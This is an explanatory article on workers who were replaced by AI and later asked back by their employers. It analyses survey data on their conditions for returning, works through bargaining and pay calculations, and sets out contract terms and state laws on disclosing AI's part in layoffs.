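Tilo cites no evidence that employers who follow these steps reverse fewer layoffs, but the second and third steps address growing demand and premature cuts, which an assessment of employees' skills alone would miss. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls a week and each agent can handle 250, so it employs 40 agents. If a bot takes 2,000 calls, the company needs 32 agents and may cut eight. If calls then rise 15% to 11,500, it needs 38. If the bot also turns out to handle only 1,000 calls, it needs 42, two more than before the layoffs.

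## What workers want before they return

Former staff may want better terms before they return to an employer that cut too many jobs. SHL reported workers' conditions for the US and the UK together, apparently from people whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. Of these, 51% wanted a substantial pay increase, 42% wanted specific job security guarantees, and 40% wanted full transparency about the use of AI in their role. Canadian HR Reporter adds that 8% would refuse to return under any circumstances.

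| Answer | Share | People, if about 328 answered | Sampling error | Sampling error if all 2,036 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial pay increase | 51% | 167 | ±5.4 points | ±2.2 points |
| Job security guarantees | 42% | 138 | ±5.3 points | ±2.1 points |
| Transparency about AI | 40% | 131 | ±5.3 points | ±2.1 points |
| Would not return | 8% | 26 | ±2.9 points | ±1.2 points |

If only the 328 answered, the true share wanting a substantial raise is probably between 46% and 56%, so we can't conclude that a majority wanted one. Pay was probably the most common demand, but the margin of error on its nine-point lead over job security depends on how many people chose both. It would be about 7.6 points if the two choices were independent, and more than nine if hardly anyone chose both. Job security and transparency are only two points apart, which is too close to rank them with any confidence.

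Hong and the HR trade press give the pay figure only for the two countries together. The sampling error for the 197 Americans alone would be about 7 points, so an American result slightly under 50% would be consistent with the combined 51%, even though a journalist would call one "nearly half" and the other "just over half".

The coverage also doesn't define "substantial". One respondent may have had 5% in mind and another 30%, so an employer can't use the 51% figure to estimate the cost of rehiring.

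### Who answered, and how many answers they gave

The respondents were most likely workers who had been asked back. They can't all have returned, since some would refuse to. SmarterArticles describes the 8% as a share of workers replaced by AI, which could include people who were never asked back. But its later post bases the 8% on roughly 326 people who had been asked back, almost the same as the 328 in the table.

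Even within that group, those who had returned could report what they had asked for, while those still considering an offer could only say what they would want. The published percentages combine both kinds of answer and include any false positives.

The four percentages add up to 141%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer or have answered a separate question about each condition. If the 8% who would refuse to return chose nothing else, the other 92% named an average of about 1.4 of the three conditions.

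On the same assumption, 41% of the group, or about 135 people, neither asked for a substantial raise nor ruled out a return. Some may have wanted only a guarantee or more openness, and others may have had no conditions.

### How many would refuse

According to Bussewitz, SHL's Lucy Beaumont told the Associated Press that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off. The 8% (26 of 328 people) seems low for that, but someone can dislike the idea of going back and still accept for enough money. In SHL's survey, that person would be among the 51% who wanted a raise.

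Other surveys have found far more reluctance. O'Bannon (2026), in *Nearly Half of Laid-Off Workers Would Return to the Employer*, reports that 52% of men and 39% of women would return to the employer that laid them off. In the Glassdoor poll reported by Fortune, 58% of all professionals ruled out a return, and 46% of those in tech said they would go back.

Several differences could explain why SHL's figure is so much lower:

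- SHL's question apparently offered conditions as well as a refusal. People who would say no to a plain offer could choose a raise or a guarantee instead.
- Employers choose whom to ask back, and they may avoid people who left angry.
- People who had already returned were unlikely to say they would refuse. If half of the 328 had gone back, the 26 refusals would be 16% of those who hadn't.

Workers may also be less likely to refuse an offer than they say. SmarterArticles points out that someone who tells a pollster they would never return may accept six months later because the rent is due.

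The estimated share of laid-off workers whom employers ask back, based on Visier's payroll records, also depends on the refusal rate used. It is 12.6% if 58% refuse and 5.8% if 8% refuse.

### What returning workers earn

There is little evidence on what people earn after they return, and most of it is forecasts. Forrester forecasts offshore jobs and lower wages, according to TNW, while Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more, according to Tilo. Both could be right, because an employer can spend more on filling a job even if the job pays less.

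Suppose a company lays off someone who earns $60,000 and pays $10,000 in severance. It later spends $12,000 to recruit and train a replacement, who earns $52,000. The severance, the recruiting and training costs, and the first year's salary come to $74,000, or 23% more than the old salary, although the job now pays 13% less. This leaves out what the company saved while the job was vacant and what it spent on AI.

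Joshua Lemon, co-founder of the benefits communication platform FlashBenefits, says the true cost of adopting AI includes much more than wages. WorldatWork, an association for people who manage pay and benefits, quotes his list, which includes recruitment, retraining, dissatisfied customers and work that has to be redone. SmarterArticles therefore goes too far when it concludes from Gartner's forecast that a meaningful share of the savings from AI layoffs will go into higher salaries.

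TNW makes the opposite mistake. It claims in its headline that employers are rehiring the people AI replaced and "paying them less to come back", but the article offers only Forrester's forecast about jobs. If a company moves a job abroad, it hires someone else, so the former worker doesn't take a pay cut.

Workers who return on their old salary may still be worse off than before the layoff. SmarterArticles notes that they may have lost seniority, pension contributions and health cover. Losing seniority can also reduce their holiday or severance if it determines either.

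Stories about rehired workers usually include little about pay. For example, in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, Maria Colacurcio (2026), chief executive of the software company Syndio, describes how the company cut the job of Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist, in May and rehired him in August. She writes a newsletter about compensation, but the article doesn't include what Vidales earned before or after. It also isn't a clear case of AI rebounding, because although Syndio was reorganising around AI, Colacurcio doesn't claim that AI took over his work, and Vidales applied for a newly opened role.

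Payroll records showing each person's pay before the layoff and after the return would provide better data. They would still leave out people who turned down an offer, and people probably turn down the lowest offers most often.

### When a former worker can ask for more

A former worker's bargaining power depends on what it would cost the employer to hire someone else and on what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose the worker used to earn $60,000, and an outsider would cost the same in salary plus $12,000 to recruit and train. If the former worker needs no training, the employer could pay them up to $72,000 in the first year without spending more than it would on the outsider. The $12,000 is a one-time saving, so it justifies a signing bonus more easily than a permanent raise.

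The lowest offer worth accepting depends on the worker's situation. Someone out of work might take $50,000, but someone who now earns $64,000 elsewhere has no financial reason to return for less. The risk of another layoff raises that minimum:

1. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the old employer will cut the job again within a year, and that the cut would cost the worker four months' pay.
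2. The average loss is 1/5 × 4/12, or 6.7% of a year's salary.
3. To match a secure $64,000, the salary would have to be 64,000 / (1 − 0.067), or about $68,600.

Pay 14% above the old salary would leave the worker no better off than staying in the current job. SmarterArticles calls the pay demand a "hazard premium".

SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so many of those asked back may have had a current salary to compare with the offer. People still out of work would probably have accepted less, so including them might have lowered the 51%. The effect could be small, because some respondents had presumably returned to their old employer and had no other job to bargain with.

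A former employee's advantage over an outsider also depends on why the employer reversed the cut. If the work turned out to need institutional knowledge that AI lacked, the former employee already has it, while an outsider would need months to acquire it. If demand grew, any qualified person may do, and the former employee has a smaller advantage, mostly from needing less training.

Timing can help either side. People Matters, an HR news site, reports a survey in which 52.1% of HR leaders said their organisations had rehired for eliminated roles within six months, and another 17.8% had started within three. A former employee still knows the systems and the customers after so short a gap. But the employer may be calling while the person is still looking for work and worried about money.

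AI skills could strengthen a returning worker's case. *Workers feared AI would kill jobs. Instead, it could boost their paychecks* (Burleigh, 2026) cites a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half in which 72% of employers said they would pay more for recruits with such skills. The survey recorded employers' intentions, so it doesn't show how much extra anyone received. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that a returning worker could propose a larger role that combines AI with their expertise. A retail employee, for example, could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements, which might justify a raise.

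Many workers seem willing to retrain, and 47% in SHL's 2026 survey would rather do so than lose their job. A year earlier, 48.0% of the Americans SHL surveyed, or 484 people, would have taken online courses or certifications, but only 28.6% would have given up personal time to learn. The lower figure suggests that willingness to retrain depends partly on whether workers have to use their own time. Beaumont advises people with a rehiring offer to ask for training and for a clear idea of how their career could develop. The 47% figure doesn't show how many of them would make training a condition of returning, because the question was about keeping a job and probably went to everyone in the survey.

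Laid-off union members may have a right to be recalled before the company hires new people, according to Taylor, an HR executive who answers readers' questions for USA Today. But the union's contract often sets the pay, which leaves returning workers less to negotiate individually.

Former workers have the least bargaining power when the employer doesn't need them. If the company in the example could fill the job abroad for $40,000, including all hiring costs, it would have no financial reason to pay even the $50,000 that an unemployed worker might accept. Forrester's forecast of offshore hiring implies that many people would be in that position.

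Employers can also misjudge how easily people could find work elsewhere. When Syndio cut jobs in May, it gave some of the remaining employees more responsibility and a quota. Colacurcio assumed they would stay because jobs were harder to find, but several resigned within a few months. Resignations like these would normally help a former employee negotiate.

### Why a raise may not be enough

Research on broken promises at work helps explain why people asked for guarantees and openness as well as money. Organisational psychologists use the term *psychological contract* for what employees believe they and their employer owe each other, written down or not. An employee may believe, for example, that good work earns a secure job, although a US employer can usually end the job at any time.

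Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau measured how often employers break such contracts in *Violating the psychological contract* (1994). According to SmarterArticles, they surveyed 128 management graduates when they were recruited and again two years later. By then, 54.8% reported that their employer had violated its obligations. These graduates tended to trust their employer less and were more likely to intend to leave.

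The study can't show how much of the distrust the violations caused, because people who already distrust an employer may be quicker to see a broken promise. It also followed management graduates in the years after they were hired, whereas SHL's respondents said they had lost their work to AI. Being replaced is a more serious breach than most, so it could well damage trust more, but the study didn't measure that.

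A written guarantee would give a returning worker more assurance than simply believing the job is secure, which proved wrong the first time. It could also replace part of a raise. If the employer in the earlier example promised four months' pay if it laid the worker off again, the worker would no longer need the extra $4,600 a year to cover that risk.

Openness about AI would help the worker judge the risk. SmarterArticles suggests asking which tasks the system handles, how often it makes mistakes, who checks its output, and what happens to the job if the system improves. The last question matters most for someone rehired because the AI wasn't good enough. AI is improving quickly, so a system that needs close supervision now may need much less in a year. Beaumont told Bussewitz that people considering a return also ask how AI might affect their chances of promotion.

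However, workers who have never lost a job to AI may want the same things. In SHL's 2025 survey, 39.1% of respondents worried that AI would cause job losses, and SHL found that most employees didn't fully trust their employer's use of AI. To learn how much being replaced adds to these concerns, SHL would have to ask similar workers who kept their jobs what they would want from a new offer, and compare the answers.

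Some of the damage is personal and has little to do with pay or job security. Vidales told Colacurcio that returning felt like "sneaking back in the house after I got kicked out". When Syndio reactivated his account, he found the company's restructuring announcement still in his inbox and thought it was impersonal. Colacurcio regrets that it had no kind words for the people who were leaving. Lemon advises employers who want former staff back to offer fair pay and also acknowledge why the earlier decision fell short.

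## Putting the terms of a return in writing

Most American jobs come with no promise that they will last, so a returning worker who wants that promise has to negotiate for it. Under *at-will employment*, the usual arrangement in every state except Montana, either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason. Replacing a worker with software is generally a lawful reason, even if the employer has already replaced that worker once.

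A manager who says "your job is safe this time" probably hasn't made an enforceable promise, because the statement doesn't specify how long the job will last or what the employer will owe if it ends. The offer letter may also describe the job as at-will and say that the letter replaces all earlier promises. In most states, courts won't normally enforce a spoken contract that can't be completed within a year of being made. That can rule out even a clear promise, made in December, of a 12-month job starting in January.

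An enforceable promise specifies a period or a sum of money, such as three months' pay if the company cuts the job before the end of 2027. Someone authorized to commit the company has to sign it, and the at-will clause has to make an exception for it.

### Find out why the job came back

The risk of another layoff depends partly on why the company is making the offer, and is higher if a better AI system could take over the job. A worker can ask what has changed since the layoff, how long the job is funded, and when the company will next review the AI system. An employer can reasonably answer all three questions without revealing its plans. If it won't answer, the worker has a reason to ask for stronger guarantees.

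The worker should also ask whether the job is permanent. Some companies may offer only temporary or contract work, though Joshua Lemon of FlashBenefits told WorldatWork that they shouldn't treat former employees as "an emergency workforce that can simply be switched back on". An independent contractor usually gets no health cover or unemployment insurance, and would pay about $6,000 more in payroll taxes on a fee of $92,000 than an employee would on the same amount.

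Anyone receiving unemployment benefits should check the state's rules before declining, because refusing suitable work can end the payments.

### Reread the severance agreement

A severance agreement usually gives a laid-off worker money in return for a *release*, a promise not to sue over the job or how it ended. Some agreements also have a clause requiring workers who return early to repay severance. If a worker on $80,000 received 20 weeks' severance, about $30,800, and goes back after eight weeks, a clause covering the other 12 weeks would require repaying about $18,500. That is more than a $12,000 raise would bring in during the first year. The employer has already spent this money, so it is reasonable to ask for repayment to be waived. The waiver should be in writing, and so should a waiver of any clause in which the worker agreed never to reapply.

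A release normally covers events up to the day the worker signs it, so it doesn't excuse what the employer does after the return. A worker who hasn't signed yet may give up a valuable claim by doing so. For example, an employer that gave too little notice of a mass layoff can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits under the federal WARN Act. In a group layoff, workers aged 40 or over must get at least 45 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims, and seven days to cancel after signing. An offer to return may also help a worker who doubts that the company really eliminated the job. That worker has good reason to talk to an employment lawyer before signing anything, including a new release attached to the offer.

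### Agree on pay and past service

The offer letter should state the salary, the start date, and how the employer will calculate any bonus. If the offer includes a signing bonus, the worker should check for a clause that requires them to repay it if they leave early. California's AB 692 bans some of these "stay-or-pay" terms in contracts made since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law still allows employers to require repayment of a signing bonus under several conditions, including that the worker chose to leave or lost the job through misconduct. In other states, a returning worker can ask for the same condition, so that they keep the bonus if they are laid off again.

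The letter should also restore the worker's past service. Suppose a worker earning $84,000 had ten years of service before the layoff, and the company pays one week's severance for each year. If the company cuts the job again a year after the worker returns, the severance would be 11 weeks' pay, about $17,800, with the old service restored and one week's pay, about $1,600, without it. Restoring service adds little to the employer's immediate costs, so the employer may agree to it more readily than to a raise.

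Federal law already protects some of these rights. For example, if a worker returns within five years, a retirement plan usually has to count their earlier service towards *vesting*, the point at which the employer's contributions belong to the worker for good. It's still worth asking for a sentence in the offer letter that gives the original start date and lists the benefits that date applies to.

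### Choose a form of job security

Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown, suggested to Bussewitz that workers seek a commitment such as a one-year renewable contract, with a buyout if the job ends sooner. The contract's value depends mostly on the size of the buyout, which his suggestion leaves open. A buyout equal to the rest of the year's pay guarantees a full year's income, but a buyout of one month's pay guarantees little more than a month's. The employer also doesn't have to renew the contract, so the worker should ask for a decision at least 60 days before it ends.

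The table compares a fixed term with three other kinds of protection, for a worker on $84,000.

| Protection | Owed if the job ends after 6 months | Owed if it ends after 18 months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year fixed term, full buyout | $42,000 | nothing, unless renewed | runs out after a year |
| Three months' notice | $21,000 in wages | $21,000 in wages | the worker may have to keep working |
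| Three months' agreed severance | $21,000 | $21,000 | usually requires a new release |
| Union recall rights | no money | no money | useless if the job never returns |

Notice and severance have the same cash value here, but severance leaves the worker free to start another job at once. Both can still apply after the first year, when a better AI system may be a greater threat to the job. An employer can reasonably offer either to most staff, since severance costs nothing unless the employer cuts the job. A full year's guarantee is a larger commitment, and a worker is more likely to get it if nobody else can do the work.

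Some fixed-term contracts let the employer end the job early on 30 days' notice, so a one-year term guarantees only a month of work. Most contracts also let the employer dismiss the worker for "cause" without a buyout. The contract should define cause as serious misconduct or something similar, and state that it doesn't include automation, restructuring or a lack of work.

A union contract usually sets how long laid-off members keep the right to be recalled and who is recalled first, often by seniority. A union member should therefore check with the union before negotiating as a new hire, and ask whether the right will apply again after a second layoff.

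State law occasionally creates recall rights too. California gives them to hospitality workers laid off for reasons related to COVID-19, but the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that they expire on 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), earlier drafts of a California bill on AI layoffs would have given affected workers at employers with more than 100 workers a right of first bid on the employer's other positions. The legislature removed that right before passing the bill.

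### Compare a higher salary with a guaranteed year

Suppose a worker who used to earn $80,000 has two offers. Offer A pays $92,000 without a guarantee. Offer B pays $84,000 and guarantees the first year's pay even if the employer cuts the job early. The risk is that the worker is dismissed again after six months and has no other income for the rest of the year.

1. If the job lasts all year, Offer A pays $8,000 more.
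2. If the job ends after six months, Offer A has paid $46,000, which is $38,000 less than Offer B.
3. If *q* is the chance of dismissal, Offer A pays 92,000 − 46,000*q* on average in the first year.
4. This equals $84,000 when *q* is 8,000 / 46,000, or 17.4%.

Offer B is therefore worth more in the first year if the risk of dismissal is above about 17%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2025 work out to about 13 layoffs and discharges for every 100 people in work. That includes seasonal jobs, so the risk in an ordinary permanent job is lower. A risk of 17% would be high for most jobs, but it is plausible for one that the employer has already cut.

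The break-even point moves if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Offer B is worth more above |
|---|---|
| Dismissal after six months, no other income | 17% |
| Dismissal after three months | 12% |
| Dismissal after nine months | 35% |
| $11,700 in unemployment benefits, under Offer A only | 23% |
| New $80,000 job three months after dismissal, guarantee paid in full | 17% |
| The same new job, but its pay reduces the guarantee | 31% |
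| Two years' pay counted, with no dismissal in the second year | 30% |

The contract's wording determines which of the two rows about a new job applies. When an employer breaks a fixed-term contract, US courts usually subtract from the damages what the worker earned elsewhere, or could have earned with reasonable effort. The contract can prevent this by stating that the employer owes the full buyout even if the worker finds another job.

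These are averages, and someone without savings may sensibly choose Offer B at a risk of 10%, because six months without pay would hurt more than an extra $8,000 would help. The guarantee also needn't cost the employer anything, since an employer that keeps the worker all year pays $8,000 less under Offer B than under Offer A.

A compromise may suit both sides. Suppose Offer C pays $90,000, plus three months' severance if the employer cuts the job during the first year. A worker dismissed after six months would receive $67,500, so the average payout is 90,000 − 22,500*q*. Offer C is worth more than the other two offers when the risk of dismissal is between about 9% and 27%.

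### Check what the law requires employers to disclose about AI

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires employers to disclose that AI caused a layoff. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* explains that the WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of layoffs affecting 50 or more workers at one location. The notice doesn't have to say whether AI was a cause. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, is still a bill (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

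Three states have gone further:

| State | From | What the employer must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2025 | whether technology is a reason for a mass layoff, and which technology | the state |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2026 | whether a mass layoff is related to AI or other technological change | the state |
| California, SB 951 | probably 1 January 2027 | the jobs and tasks AI is replacing in a mass layoff, and the type of system | workers, the state and local officials |
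| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | that a decision to fire or discipline someone relied mainly on AI | the worker concerned |

New York's rule has produced little information so far. According to Entrepreneur, employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the cuts and then name the technology. Giella reports that no notice has cited AI in the year since the rule changed, although employers across the country often cite AI when they announce job cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

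Connecticut's wording is broader and, in National Law Review's interpretation, requires an employer to disclose whether AI or other technology was a contributing factor. The notice goes to the state's labour department, so a worker may have to ask for a copy.

SB 951 will be the most useful to a returning worker, who can compare the tasks listed in the layoff notice with those in the new offer. The signed text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer decides whether it did, so it could still leave AI out of the notice. The law covers only layoffs of at least 50 employees within 30 days, at workplaces with 75 or more people. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the signed text, describes an old draft and wrongly lists 90 days' notice and the right of first bid.

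Sources also differ on when SB 951 takes effect. Giella gives July 2027, but the law's text sets no start date, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. July 2027 is the start date of SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the same time, as Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) confirms.

SB 947 covers the use of AI to help decide whom to fire. It doesn't apply when a manager replaces a worker with a chatbot but doesn't use AI to help make that decision. When the law does apply, a person must check the decision against other information. The worker must receive a description of the data used and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026).

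More states may follow. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026) lists bills in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota. New Jersey's bill would require 90 days' notice when an employer lays off more than 25 people because of AI.

The UK has no law that specifically requires employers to disclose AI's part in redundancies. But an employer proposing to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days must consult their representatives and give its reasons in writing, which should include AI if it is one of them.

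### Write AI's part in the job into the contract

None of these US rules requires an employer to tell someone it is rehiring how it uses AI in the job. A California bill that would have made employers disclose their use of AI at work died in committee this year, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws* (2026). A returning worker therefore needs a clause in the contract or a signed attachment to it, covering at least these points:

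- Which tasks the AI system does and which the worker does. "Supports the team" is too vague, but "drafts replies to billing questions, which the worker approves" is clear enough to show later whether the job has changed.
- Who checks the system's output, how much time they have, and who is responsible for mistakes. Checking 200 chatbot conversations a day at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time for anything else.
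- What data the employer collects about the worker, who can see it, how long the employer keeps it, and whether it can use the data for discipline or to train an AI system.
- How much notice the worker gets before AI takes over any of the listed tasks.

Training data matters especially to someone who takes up Holtom's idea of auditing a chatbot, because the auditor's corrections may improve the chatbot until it needs much less auditing. An employer is unlikely to give up the right to use those corrections, but it could agree to pay severance if the improved chatbot replaces the auditor.

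The data clause can follow Connecticut law. From October 2027, employers there must give workers details of AI tools used in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. According to Payroll People, these details include the tool's name and purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. An employer may withhold trade secrets, but must then disclose that it is withholding information and on what basis, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). A contract can use the same rule, so that the employer keeps its secrets and the worker knows that information is missing.

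The notice clause should cover changes in how tasks are divided between the worker and AI, because a supplier may update its software every few weeks and the employer may not know in advance. Few employers could honestly promise that AI will never take over more of the job. Sixty days' notice is a more reasonable request, and it matches the period the WARN Act requires for mass layoffs. The contract can also let the worker leave with the agreed severance if AI takes over most of the listed tasks. Otherwise the employer could avoid paying severance by giving the worker fewer hours or less skilled work until they resign.
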